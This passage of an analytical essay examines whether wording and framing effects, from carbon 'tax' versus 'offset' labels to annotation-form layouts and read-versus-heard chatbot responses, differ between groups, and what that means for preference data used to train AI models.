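Frame separability is the hardest of the four assumptions to defend here. The participants in Study 2 knew the price of each ticket and what the money was for, but they may have relied on their own beliefs about the rest, such as that a government would spend the money badly or raise the charge later. Someone who would pay for an offset but not a tax for these reasons has not made a mistake, because the label carries information for them, as in Sher and McKenzie's ground beef example.

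A follow-up gives some support to this view. Hardisty, Beall and colleagues (2019), in *A carbon price by another name may seem sweeter*, asked people about airline charges that differed in their label and in whether they fell on fuel producers and importers ("upstream") or on consumers ("downstream"). A co-author, Romero-Canyas (2019), in *Study: Consumers willing to pay carbon offsets for air travel*, describes an experiment in which 588 Americans chose between five pairs of flights. When one flight in each pair included a $14 upstream offset, participants chose it about 72% of the time, compared with between 54% and 62% for flights with the other charges. In a final experiment, participants said they preferred offsets to taxes because offsets would do more for the environment.

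Hardisty and colleagues found that people thought the upstream offset, unlike the other charges, addressed both the causes and the consequences of emissions, and that this belief predicted their preference. In the University of British Columbia's *How to make carbon pricing more palatable to air travellers*, Hardisty adds that people consider oil companies more responsible for climate change than they consider themselves. That would explain a preference for upstream charges, which really do differ in who is billed, but not a preference for one name over another.

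The name alone seems to have had a smaller effect than in 2010. The results for both downstream charges were between 54% and 62%, so changing "tax" to "offset" on a charge to consumers changed the result for the whole sample by at most 8 points. The comparable figure for Study 2, again assuming Study 1's mix of parties, is about 18 points. Part of the difference may come from the new descriptions of who pays. The totals don't show whether the label still affected the parties differently.

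People can also infer costs from a policy's name. In *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample and held environmental impact constant across policies. Respondents preferred taxes on producers to taxes on consumers, and their preferences reflected how they expected each policy to affect their electricity bills. The prices shown in Study 2 would have limited such guesses about the ticket itself, but not about how a carbon tax might affect other prices.

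If everyone took "offset" to mean that the money would do more good, Democrats should have responded to it too, but in Study 2 they moved by only 2 points. An explanation based on information therefore has to assume that the word suggests different things to people in different parties, perhaps because they disagree about how well governments spend money. The labels would then lack what survey researchers call measurement invariance, and removing the effect as mere framing might also remove a real disagreement about policy.

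### When a label moves people in both directions

The 2-point difference among Democrats is a net figure. Suppose that 20% of Democrats would pay for an offset but not a tax, and that another 18% would pay a tax but not for an offset, perhaps because they see offsets as a way for companies to avoid cutting emissions. The totals in Study 2 would not change. But only 62% of Democrats would be consistent choosers, not 98%, and the label would determine the choice of the other 38%, even though the party as a whole seemed unaffected by it.

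The thoughts Democrats listed contain a slight hint of this. Democrats tended to list more supportive thoughts about the costlier ticket when it included a tax than when it included an offset, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Engstrom and colleagues (2026) later found that presenting climate policy in left-wing, environmentalist terms, rather than neutral ones, lowered support among left-leaning voters, the people those terms might seem designed to attract. Right-leaning voters barely reacted. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber had wondered whether conservatives are more sensitive to framing in general, or whether a different word could affect Democrats but not others. The 2026 result favors the second possibility, though it comes from a different kind of frame.

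The monotonicity assumption is false if the label moves any subgroup in the opposite direction from the others. Goldin and Reck test for this in pension data and find no such subgroup. All three parties in Study 2 also moved in the same direction, but the test can't detect opposing movements within a party.

Part of the result holds without the assumption. People who do the opposite of what the label encourages, whom Goldin and Reck call frame-defiers, look like consistent choosers in the data. Under "tax" they seem to always choose the costlier ticket, and under "offset" the cheaper one. Random assignment divides them evenly between the two labels, so they pull the formula's answer toward 50% but not past it.

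If, for example, 10% of Republicans are frame-defiers, subtracting them reduces the share who chose the costlier ticket under "tax" from 26% to 16%, and the share who chose the cheaper one under "offset" from 42% to 32%. The true share of consistent Republicans who prefer the costlier ticket would then be 16/48, or 33%, not 38%.

If the other three assumptions hold, at least 63% of consistent Democrats and at most 38% of consistent Republicans prefer the costlier ticket. The gap between them is at least 25 points, ignoring sampling error. Without monotonicity, the ranges for whole parties are much wider. Anywhere from 26% to 100% of Democrats and from 0% to 84% of Republicans could prefer the costlier ticket. For Independents, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

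### What the people who follow the label want

Goldin and Reck show why it is risky to fill the gap in the Republican figures by assuming that label-followers want the same thing as the consistent choosers in their party. At a large American company, 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 86% when they had to opt out. The formula implies that 63% of employees were consistent choosers, and that 78% of those wanted to join.

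But employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to want a pension. So the employees who followed the default were disproportionately people with less reason to join.

Estimates of what label-followers want depend on what one assumes about them. When Goldin and Reck treated label-followers as similar to consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race, they estimated that 71% of them wanted to join. When they assumed that people follow the default because the choice matters little to them, the estimate fell to 56%. The estimates differed by 15 points even though Goldin and Reck had detailed records on 9,887 employees, far more than the 337 participants in Study 2.

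Similarly, Republicans who follow the label may be moderates whose preferences resemble those of Democrats, in which case 38% would be too low for the party as a whole. Or they may have given carbon charges little thought and have no underlying preference. Query theory makes the second possibility plausible, because it says that people construct their choice from whatever reasons come to mind first. On that view, the analysis can only estimate the preferences of consistent choosers, and the range of 26% to 58% doesn't contain a true figure for the whole party.

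Even the consistent choosers' answers may not reflect their real preferences. Nobody in these studies had to pay for a ticket, and Hardisty, Johnson and Weber acknowledge that some participants may have chosen the costlier one to look or feel good. Someone who did this under both labels would be counted as a consistent chooser with a real preference for the costlier ticket. Goldin and Reck state that their method removes only the effect of the frame that the experiment varied. Any bias that is the same under both labels remains, so the figures for all three parties could be too high.

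Frame exogeneity is a smaller concern, since the participants who saw the tax label and those who saw the offset label had similar demographic profiles. But participants reported their party only after making their choices. Reading about and rejecting a carbon tax might have led a few people to call themselves Republicans when they would otherwise have chosen "none of the above". Asking about party before showing either label would avoid this problem.

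### Later tests of the word "tax"

Sussman and Olivola (2011) reported in *Axe the Tax* that the word "tax" also affects purchases unrelated to carbon, as it should if the word itself puts some people off. In their first experiment, 76% of participants said they would drive 30 minutes to buy a television tax-free, presented as equivalent to an 8% discount. Only 59% said they would do so for an ordinary 9% discount, which would save them more.

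In a later experiment, this aversion was strongest among supporters of parties that generally favor lower taxes. When those supporters first considered good uses of their tax payments, their aversion weakened and their preferences became indistinguishable from those of people who identify with other parties. Similarly, in Study 3, the party gap shrank when Republicans began with reasons to pay the carbon tax.

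The effect replicated poorly. In *Are consumption taxes really disliked more than equivalent costs?*, Olsen, Kogler and colleagues (2019) repeated the first two of the five experiments with larger samples, after submitting their plans for review. In the television experiment, 66% of American participants would make the drive for the tax-free offer and 64% for the ordinary discount. In Britain, where the discounts were larger and the drive longer, the figures were 80% and 79%. In the other experiment, on how long people would wait in line, they found a small effect in the United States and none in Britain.

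Olsen and colleagues also checked whether political party or ideology changed the effect in the television experiment, and neither did. They ran 21 such tests, covering income, attitudes to tax and other characteristics. The only statistically significant result was that the label made more difference to Americans who disliked paying taxes, and about one significant result in 21 tests is likely to appear by chance.

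The replications count against the idea that Americans, or Republicans in particular, react badly to the word "tax" in every context, but they are not a failed replication of the carbon studies. They tested a discount on a television rather than a charge for pollution, and they left out the experiment in which Sussman and Olivola had found a difference between parties. The overall effect was also close to zero, so it is not surprising that party did not change it. All three carbon studies came from the same team, and a large repeat of Study 2, with results reported separately by party, would test their finding better than more experiments on discounts.

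## How often group differences in framing effects hold up

The carbon tax and offset study is one of 121 experiments that Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*. The experiments appeared in 46 journals between 2007 and June 2020, and 111 of them (92%) reported a significant framing effect. Ninety-seven also reported whether the effect differed between groups, such as supporters of different parties, and 85 of those found at least one significant difference. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that framing effects almost always differ between groups.

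Chance could have produced some of the 85. Fesenfeld and colleagues counted a study if any of its group comparisons was significant, and a study can include many. Suppose a frame affects everyone equally, and a researcher tests whether the effect differs by age, sex, education, income, party or region. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With 14 tests, it is just over half. None of the studies that published their data had been preregistered, so readers can't tell how many comparisons the researchers tried.

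Few of the studies reported whether they had enough participants to detect a difference between groups. A sample large enough to measure a frame's overall effect may contain only a few dozen people from each group under each wording. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2017) warn in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and the Effects of Heterogeneous Treatments* that simple differences between averages in small samples are likely to reflect random variation.

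The review covers emphasis frames, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of rephrasing a question. Fesenfeld and colleagues left out equivalence frames because their search found only four such experiments on climate or the environment. They did include experiments that swap one term for another, such as "global warming" for "climate change".

### Null results that went unpublished

Fesenfeld and colleagues also wrote to all 173 researchers who ran the experiments, and 63 replied. Of these, 50 had found non-significant framing effects, 38 had tried to publish them, and 24 had succeeded. Most of those 24 had published the null result alongside a significant one. One recalled that it helped to have found an effect for negative frames, though not for positive ones.

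The survey asked about framing effects in general, but the same pressure could easily inflate the number of group differences. A researcher whose frame had no overall effect can still publish if it seems to have worked on one group, such as Republicans. The replies probably understate the problem, because the survey went only to researchers who had published at least one of the experiments and missed those who found nothing and gave up.

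### When a party difference is really an education difference

Random assignment makes the people who see one wording comparable to those who see the other, but Republicans and Democrats may still differ in age, education and income. If one of these traits changes how people react to the wording, researchers who analyze only party will attribute the difference in reactions to party. Fesenfeld and colleagues call this omitted interaction bias.

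In a hypothetical example, a new wording raises support for a policy by 30 points among people without a degree and by 10 points among people with one, whichever party they support. 80% of party X's supporters have no degree, compared with 30% of party Y's.

| Effect of the wording, in points | Without a degree | With a degree | Whole party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party X | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| Party Y | 30 | 10 | 16 |

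The wording seems to affect party X more, although party makes no difference among people with the same education. The apparent gap is the true party gap, which is zero, plus the difference that education makes multiplied by the difference in the parties' education:

$$0 + (30 - 10) \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 10 \text{ points}$$

To fix this, the analyst has to include a term for the interaction between wording and education. An ordinary control for education would not be enough, because it only allows for graduates being more or less supportive on average, and here graduates differ in how much the wording changes their answers.

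Whether the bias matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. Party X's supporters do move by 26 points and party Y's by 16, and Fesenfeld and colleagues accept comparisons of this kind as descriptions. A developer who recruited more annotators from party X would get more of the wording's effect in the data, whatever caused the gap. But the gap would not necessarily appear elsewhere. It would vanish in a pool where the two parties' supporters had the same education, and balancing the pool by party would not balance it by education.

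### Ten party differences re-analyzed

Only 28 of the 121 studies had made their data public, and ten of those examined differences between American parties. All ten reported significant differences using standard methods. Fesenfeld and colleagues re-analyzed them with LASSOplus, a form of regression that includes many possible interactions at once, including those with age, education, income and gender. It shrinks an interaction's estimated effect toward zero if the interaction adds little to the predictions. In nine of the ten studies, the party effects were no longer distinguishable from zero.

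The carbon tax and offset study was one of the nine. In its re-analysis, the label's effect varied with age. This may explain some of the apparent party difference if the parties' supporters differed in age. Fesenfeld and colleagues add that a party difference may still exist but be much smaller than the original results suggested.

The party difference that held up came from an experiment by Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz with 2,267 Americans. Republicans were more likely to say the phenomenon was real when the question called it "climate change" than when it called it "global warming", while the wording made no difference to Democrats. This is the closest of the ten to changing an annotator's instructions, because the researchers varied the question itself. But a later experiment with 1,461 adults and the same two terms did not hold up in the re-analysis. Fesenfeld and colleagues point out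 that its effects were smaller and it measured a different outcome.

The re-analysis does not show that nine in ten published party differences are false. The ten studies were not a representative sample, as Fesenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. LASSOplus also discards weak estimates as well as correcting for omitted interactions, so it could remove a real but modest party difference in a small sample simply because the estimate is weak. In three of the studies, including the one on carbon charges, the re-analysis did not confirm even the frame's overall effect. Omitted interactions can't explain that, because the researchers had assigned the frames at random, so the discarding of weak estimates is probably responsible for part of the result.

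A different method might have given a different count. Grimmer and colleagues explain that methods that set most effects to zero work well when only a few traits matter, and less well when many traits each matter a little. Analysts rarely know beforehand which is the case, so Grimmer and colleagues recommend combining several methods and giving more weight to those that better predict answers left out of the analysis.

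### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Small samples are less of a problem in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various programs, and randomly varies the name of one of them. In 1985, 64.7% of respondents said that the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 19.3% said so about "welfare". *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports these figures and an average gap of 39 points across several surveys.

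A statistics tutorial, *Chapter 4 HTE I*, uses data from this experiment to show how an effect can vary between groups. The table gives the share of respondents who said that the country spends too much. (The tutorial appears to have swapped its labels for the two wordings and for the political groups. The labels here follow the survey's own coding, in which 1 means extremely liberal and 7 extremely conservative.)

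| Political views | "Welfare" | "Assistance to the poor" | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (1–3) | 32% | 6% | 26 | 1.99 |
| Moderate or conservative (4–7) | 48% | 10% | 38 | 2.08 |

The wording effect was about 12 points larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals. That difference is about 11 times its standard error, too large to plausibly be due to chance. In the tutorial's comparison of all seven categories, the effect grows steadily from the most liberal respondents to the most conservative, by about 19 points in total.

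On the log-odds scale that a reward model uses, however, one of the best-documented wording effects in survey research hardly differs between the two groups in the table. The word "welfare" multiplied the odds of answering "too much" by about seven among liberals and eight among everyone else. The extra 12 points come almost entirely from the groups' different baselines.

The way analysts count the answers can reverse the result. The share answering "too much" differs between the political groups by 16 points for "welfare" and 4 points for "assistance to the poor". But Smith used the full range of answers from the 1985 survey and found that ideology predicted them better for "assistance to the poor". The association was 0.385, compared with 0.220 for "welfare", on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

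Results on racial attitudes are also mixed. Smith compared support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" with answers to 20 questions about race. People who gave more tolerant answers tended to favor more spending under both wordings, and the average associations in 1985 were nearly the same (0.254 for "welfare" and 0.246 for "assistance to the poor"). Smith concluded that racial connotations didn't explain why "welfare" was less popular.

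In *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, Albertson and Jessee (2022) repeated the experiment in a preregistered online study of 1,590 people. They found that the word "welfare" had a much stronger effect on people who scored higher on a four-question measure of racial resentment. Attitudes may have changed since the 1980s, and the two studies measured them differently and used different statistics. The difference in statistics could explain some of the disagreement, as it does with ideology.

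Albertson and Jessee randomly varied whether participants answered the questions about race before or after the one about spending. The order did not clearly change the wording effect, though the study was too small to detect a slight change. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who want to record people's groups before showing them a frame.

The two phrases, like "tax" and "offset", may not be equivalent. Albertson and Jessee cite Huber and Paris's argument that people think they refer to different policies. Smith found that "welfare" made people think of waste and bureaucracy more than "poor" did, and that food stamps, a specific program for the poor, were about as unpopular as "welfare".

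### The case that framing effects are mostly shared

A real group difference should appear again when someone repeats the experiment. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) tested this by comparing 27 American survey experiments on nationally representative samples with repeats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The experiments covered persuasion and attitudes in general, not only framing. Many came from a program that runs experiments for researchers, and the set was not limited to published work, so it should suffer less from publication bias than the climate studies.

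The researchers calculated each experiment's effect separately for up to 16 groups, defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology or party. They then compared each group's result in the original experiment with its result in the repeat. The two differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%. That is more than the 5% expected by chance, but no group showed significant effects in opposite directions in an experiment and its repeat.

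Comparing groups within the same experiment is more informative. The groups that reacted most usually differed between the original sample and the repeat. If the group differences had held up, an experiment with a larger effect on Republicans than on Democrats in the original sample would have shown the same pattern in the repeat. Within each experiment, the effects on different groups were also close to the overall effect. Coppock and colleagues concluded that such treatments affect most groups about equally, and that researchers should be more suspicious of claims that they don't.

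If annotators react to instructions in the same way, a group difference as large as the one in the receive/avoid example would be unusual. The evidence against smaller differences is much weaker. According to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, a 2026 correction, the analyses used 69,599 observations, not the 101,745 responses given in the original article. The estimates did not change. That is about 1,300 observations for each of the 54 samples. If two groups each make up a third of such a sample, and half of each group sees each wording, the difference between their framing effects has a margin of error of about 13 points for a yes-or-no question.

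Coppock and colleagues accept that larger samples would reveal more differences, but argue that differences that take such large samples to find can't be large. That is a fair answer to whether an experiment on one group will generalize to another. It is less reassuring for a developer, because even a 5-point shift would bias the preference data if it were consistent. The study also put all nonwhite respondents in one group and covered only the United States.

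Some apparent group differences fail an even simpler test. One is the result, mentioned earlier, that left-wing, environmentalist terms put off only left-leaning voters. *Political framing for climate policy support* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,520 people in Sweden. With these terms, average support on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 2.98 to 2.90 on the left (p = 0.04) and from 2.67 to 2.64 on the right, where the frames made no significant difference.

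A significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in another do not show that the groups differ significantly. When Lindahl and colleagues tested this difference directly, they found no significant evidence that the effect of either the left-wing terms (p = 0.55) or the right-wing terms (p = 0.17) depended on political leaning. The Swedish experiment is therefore weak evidence that left-leaning voters are more sensitive to framing, or that the left and right react to different words.

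### The case that groups react differently

Even if most frames affect groups alike, some words mean different things to different groups, and an average over many experiments could hide those differences. The clearest example is a political party's name. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans the same small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, got worse or stayed about the same. The question mentioned either Barack Obama, as a Democratic president, or a Republican Congress.

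People rated the same figures less favorably when the question mentioned the party they opposed. On a scale from 0 to 100, unemployment ratings were 9.5 points lower in one sample and 5.2 points lower in another, and inflation ratings were 6.0 and 8.6 points lower. These modest differences appeared in both samples, whereas most of the group differences in Coppock and colleagues' study did not hold up across samples. Because Democrats' and Republicans' ratings moved in opposite directions, a developer who tested the wordings on equal numbers of each might see no overall effect.

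Opposite effects in different countries can also cancel out in the average. In *Prices vs. Quantities from a Citizen's Perspective*, Funke, Konc and colleagues (2026) asked each of 13,665 people in seven European countries about one form of carbon pricing, either a tax or an emissions trading system, in which companies buy certificates for what they emit. Support for trading was 1 point lower than for the tax across all seven countries, but 7 points higher in Italy and 14 points lower in Germany. Opposition to trading was 8 points lower than to the tax overall, but 8 points higher in Germany.

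This comparison tests more than wording, because taxes and trading systems work differently. The description of the trading system was about 30% longer and explained the limit on total emissions. People who read it were 10 points less likely to expect higher living costs, so some of them may have been responding to what they thought the policy would do. Germany is also a special case because its respondents came from a separate panel with unusually many Green Party supporters, and more than half had heard of the European Union's trading system, compared with around 20% in most of the other countries.

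The pattern was much less regular within countries. In the combined sample, people who thought current climate policies were too weak leaned toward the tax, but when Funke and colleagues tested each country separately, this tendency was significant only in Poland. Few of the other group differences held in most of the countries. A developer who measured how education or ideology changed the effect of a wording in one country would have little basis for applying the result to annotators in another.

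Most instructions to annotators don't mention parties or taxes, so the experiments that Coppock and colleagues collected are probably more relevant to a word like "helpful". Those experiments suggest that large differences between groups are uncommon. But the responses that annotators compare sometimes name a party, a politician or a tax. The reactions that Roush and Sood measured are more relevant in those cases, and a wording that seems harmless on average may still increase the difference between two groups' judgments.

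## Experiments that changed the annotation form

The survey experiments described so far reworded questions about policies and government spending. Researchers have also varied the forms that annotators fill in, and some then trained models on the resulting labels. The five studies below give strong evidence that the form can change the labels, but much less evidence about whether the effect differs between groups. Only one reports the effect separately for different kinds of annotators, who were judging social media posts, not a chatbot's responses.

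### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested in *Annotation Sensitivity* whether the layout of a form matters when the definitions stay the same. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial defining hate speech and offensive language, then labeled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Three annotators labeled each tweet under each layout.

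| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen, choose all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: for each tweet, hate speech first, then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: for each tweet, offensive language first, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: hate speech for every tweet, then offensive language for every tweet | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: offensive language for every tweet, then hate speech for every tweet | 31.8% | 59.0% |

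The highest and lowest figures are 6.7 points apart for hate speech and 7.4 points apart for offensive language. In log-odds, each gap is about 0.3, roughly a quarter of the shift that the word "avoid" caused in group 2 of the invented example.

Because the definitions and the two labels never changed, the layouts are close to equivalence frames. Layout A is the least equivalent because it asks people to tick every label that applies, and some may tick one and move on. Kern and colleagues suggest this as one reason for its low figures, and another is that seeing both labels together made people think harder about the difference between them. Tiredness may explain the results for D and E, where annotators used each label less often when it came in the second half of the task. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

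Developers also cannot assume that a layout effect will be the same size in the next project. Kern and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by much of the same team, in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In 2023, the same change of order, from B to C, changed the rate by only 1.4 points.

The tweets an annotator has just seen may also affect their labels. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving a text a lower subjectivity score after a run of highly subjective ones. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which doesn't remove the influence of earlier texts but keeps it from pushing every annotator's score for a given text in the same direction.

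### What the models learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues used the labels from each layout to train separate versions of BERT, an older language model that researchers often used to classify text. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets and tested on the other 750, averaging the results over ten training runs. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that annotators gave a label and its accuracy on tweets that they didn't, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

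When tested on labels from all five layouts together, the model trained on layout A was the least accurate for offensive language, at 0.772, while the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.681 for C to 0.704 for B. The layout therefore changed the models' scores by two or three points at most.

Kern and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting labels from the layout they were trained on. They should have had one if each layout had taught its model a distinctive way of judging tweets. The layout of the test labels often affected performance more than the layout of the training labels. For example, models tended to do worse on offensive language when the test labels came from layout A, whichever layout they were trained on. A model's score on labels from a single form may therefore partly reflect the form.

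A second measure records how often a model gives a higher score to a tweet with the label than to one without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks the tweets and not on the cutoff for applying the label. The choice of training layout made less difference on this measure, with scores for hate speech ranging only from 0.794 to 0.806. The layouts may have mostly changed how readily a model applied a label, with less effect on how it ranked the tweets.

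Since such a shift cancels out in pairwise comparisons, a layout could change tweet labels substantially while barely affecting pairwise choices. But the evidence for a uniform shift is indirect. The models also disagreed about individual tweets, and the model trained on A stood out most in its predictions of offensive language. Since a different group used each layout, some of that disagreement would probably have appeared even if all five layouts had been identical. A sixth group using one of the same layouts would have shown how much.

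### The missing comparison between groups

Kern and colleagues asked annotators about their demographics and checked that the five sets of annotators were similar, but they reported the layout effects only for all annotators combined. They planned to study later how annotators' characteristics interact with the layout. The public dataset includes the demographic answers, so anyone can run this analysis.

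The analysis could detect only large differences between groups. Each layout had about 183 annotators, so two equal groups would have about 92 each. Assuming that the rate at which each annotator labels hate speech has a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups' reactions to a change of layout has a margin of error of about 6 points. The largest layout effect on hate speech labels was 6.7 points, so the analysis could miss a group that reacted 50% more strongly than another.

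D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a kind of survey, reviewed OpenAI's public technical reports and product documentation from 2017 onward. They concluded that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well deployed systems reflect a plurality of views.

### Rewording the question in a driving game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question itself, rather than the layout, in their driving game, where people compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers taught participants these point values before asking for any preferences. This is an unusual advantage, because a change in the answers is then unlikely to reflect a change in what participants value.

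People who know the point values can still compare clips in more than one way. Suppose one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the destination, and another picks up nothing but gets closer. The first has a higher partial return, which is the score so far. The second has lower regret, which measures how far a vehicle's moves fall short of the best ones available. The researchers wanted to know whether they could steer people toward whichever of these standards a learning algorithm assumes.

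In the experiment on wording, each participant compared about 50 pairs of clips, and only the question differed between conditions. The researchers ran it in the ordinary game and again in a version with tunnels that move the vehicle to a random place. The last two columns show how often people's choices matched the standard the new question was meant to encourage.

| Game | New question | Intended standard | With "Which path do you prefer?" | With the new question |
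|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Expected final score | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of decisions | 65.9% | 61.2% |

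Only the first change was statistically significant. With the question about decision-making, people's choices matched the intended standard slightly less often than with the neutral question, perhaps because most people were already judging the decisions. On a separate measure of fit, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved people toward judging the quality of decisions, though it wasn't meant to. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the ordinary game by proposing candidates and voting on them, so the results are also a reason to be wary of predicting a new question's effect by intuition.

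The 10-point shift in the first row is less certain than it looks. It comes from nine people per condition, and the significance tests treated each person's choices as independent. If choices by the same person have a correlation of even 0.05, the margin of error is roughly 12 points. The researchers also replaced 33 of the 60 people they had assigned to a question in the ordinary game, because those people failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in a collision with a sheep. Excluding more than half of the participants after random assignment makes it less certain that the remaining groups are comparable.

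Still, the new questions seem to have affected what an algorithm learned. In the ordinary game, rewards learned from answers to either new question led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from answers to the neutral question. The researchers judged this by comparing performance curves, not with a statistical test.

The questions were also meant to set different standards, so someone who switches to the vehicle with the coin when asked about "immediate outcomes" is following an instruction. The result is therefore closer to the effect of replacing "helpful" with "harmless" than to that of replacing "receive" with "avoid". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not report results by group, and nine people per condition would be too few to do so. They also note that their standards mostly stop differing when an annotator judges a single chatbot response, because there is no sequence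 of decisions to evaluate.

### Showing people the score or training them

Two other changes had larger effects, but both changed more than the wording. In one experiment, the researchers displayed either the points or a measure of decision quality next to each clip and asked everyone "Which shows better behavior?" Choices matched the points standard 75.3% of the time when people could see the points, compared with 48.6% in the control condition. Choices matched the decision-quality standard 75.8% of the time when people could see that measure, compared with 55.9% in the control condition. Each condition retained 39 to 43 people.

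However, the conditions didn't use the same clips. In some pairs, one vehicle reached the end of the game and the other did not, which usually makes the choice easier. Such pairs from a second round of data collection made up about 46% of the data from people who saw the points, but 21% of the control data. Easier comparisons may therefore explain some of the 27-point gap. Developers also wouldn't have this information in practice, since they wouldn't need annotators if they could calculate a response's true score.

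In the other experiment, with ten people per condition, the researchers taught participants to apply one of the two standards and gave them feedback on practice pairs. Matches with the points standard rose from 53.7% to 75.5%, and matches with the decision standard rose from 68.8% to 75.4%. The trained groups also answered a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment can't separate the effects of the training and the wording. When the researchers trained people in the driving game and then tested them in a different game, training in the points standard still had an effect but training in the decision standard did not. Participants said the decision standard training was harder to apply.

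Large companies often train their annotators at length, so these results are relevant to real preference data. They suggest that two annotators with the same values can give different answers because they learned different procedures. If a company trained its annotators separately in each country, a difference in training could be mistaken for a difference in national values.

### Rating responses singly or in pairs

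In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared two annotation forms on real chatbot responses. They took 720 response pairs from Bai and colleagues' data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. With one form, annotators rated the quality of each response separately from 1 to 5. With the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and reported how much better it was.

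The annotators were 33 graduate students in computer science, and each judged the same responses in both formats at different times. This design shows what happens when the same person answers in two ways, which an experiment with separate groups can't do. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev treated the response with the higher rating as the preferred one, and equal ratings as no preference. Their agreement figures imply the following:

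| Judgments compared | Same answer | Only one chose neither | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, rating and comparing | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 22% | 19% |

The same person gave different answers in the two formats about as often as different people disagreed within one format, though outright reversals between formats were somewhat less common. A general habit of giving high or low ratings can't explain this, because the calculation uses only the difference between a person's two ratings. Only about a quarter of the cases that sharply divided annotators in one format also did so in the other.

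Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats probably measure different things, but their data don't quite establish this because nobody repeated either task in the same format. People who rate a response twice often change their minds, so an unknown part of the 12% is ordinary inconsistency. Repeating each task in the same format would have measured that inconsistency so it could be subtracted.

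Rating and comparing would measure the same thing if every annotator already had a settled score for each response. But if annotators form their judgments during the task, a second response gives them something to compare the first with, and may draw their attention to a detail they would otherwise have ignored. The instructions also left "quality" undefined, so a student could have thought mainly of safety in one task and of usefulness in the other.

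The study did not randomly assign people to a format, report results by group or train a reward model. All the annotators came from one university course, which limits what comparing groups could have shown. But the method would work well for comparing annotators from two countries. If each annotator judged the same responses in both formats, with some repeats, researchers could see whether one country's choices depended more on the format.

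### The same words, read or heard

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) randomly assigned people to read chatbot responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. The 94 people in the analysis, all in the United States, judged pairs of responses to 100 prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of rated conversations. They scored each response on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose one of the pair or declared a tie. About nine people judged each response in each format.

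The response with the higher average score was the same for readers and listeners on only 53 of the 100 prompts, hardly more than the 50 expected by chance. The researchers describe this as near-chance agreement between formats, but it is not strong evidence that listening changes people's preferences, because agreement within each format was also low. In a check reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers used a subset of 30 prompts and repeatedly split the readers into two random halves. The two halves gave the same response the higher average score only 54% of the time. For listeners, the figure was 56%. Smaller panels agree less, so two full panels of readers would probably agree somewhat more than 54% of the time, but many of the 47 reversals between formats could have occurred even if everyone had read the responses.

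A statistical model of the individual scores provides better evidence. It showed no overall shift toward either response, but it fitted significantly better when the effect of listening could vary by prompt. The typical variation was about 13 points on the 100-point scale. So the format probably changes some preferences, but the direction depends on the prompt, and the changes mostly cancel out in the average.

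The prompt with the largest disagreement asked for an interesting fact about fish. One response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers scored the longer response 82 and the shorter one 48, while listeners scored them 58 and 91. One listener complained that the user had asked for a single fact. The researchers picked this case as the most extreme of 100, so chance has probably exaggerated the disagreement. The listener's explanation is still plausible, because listeners can't skim two unwanted facts the way readers can.

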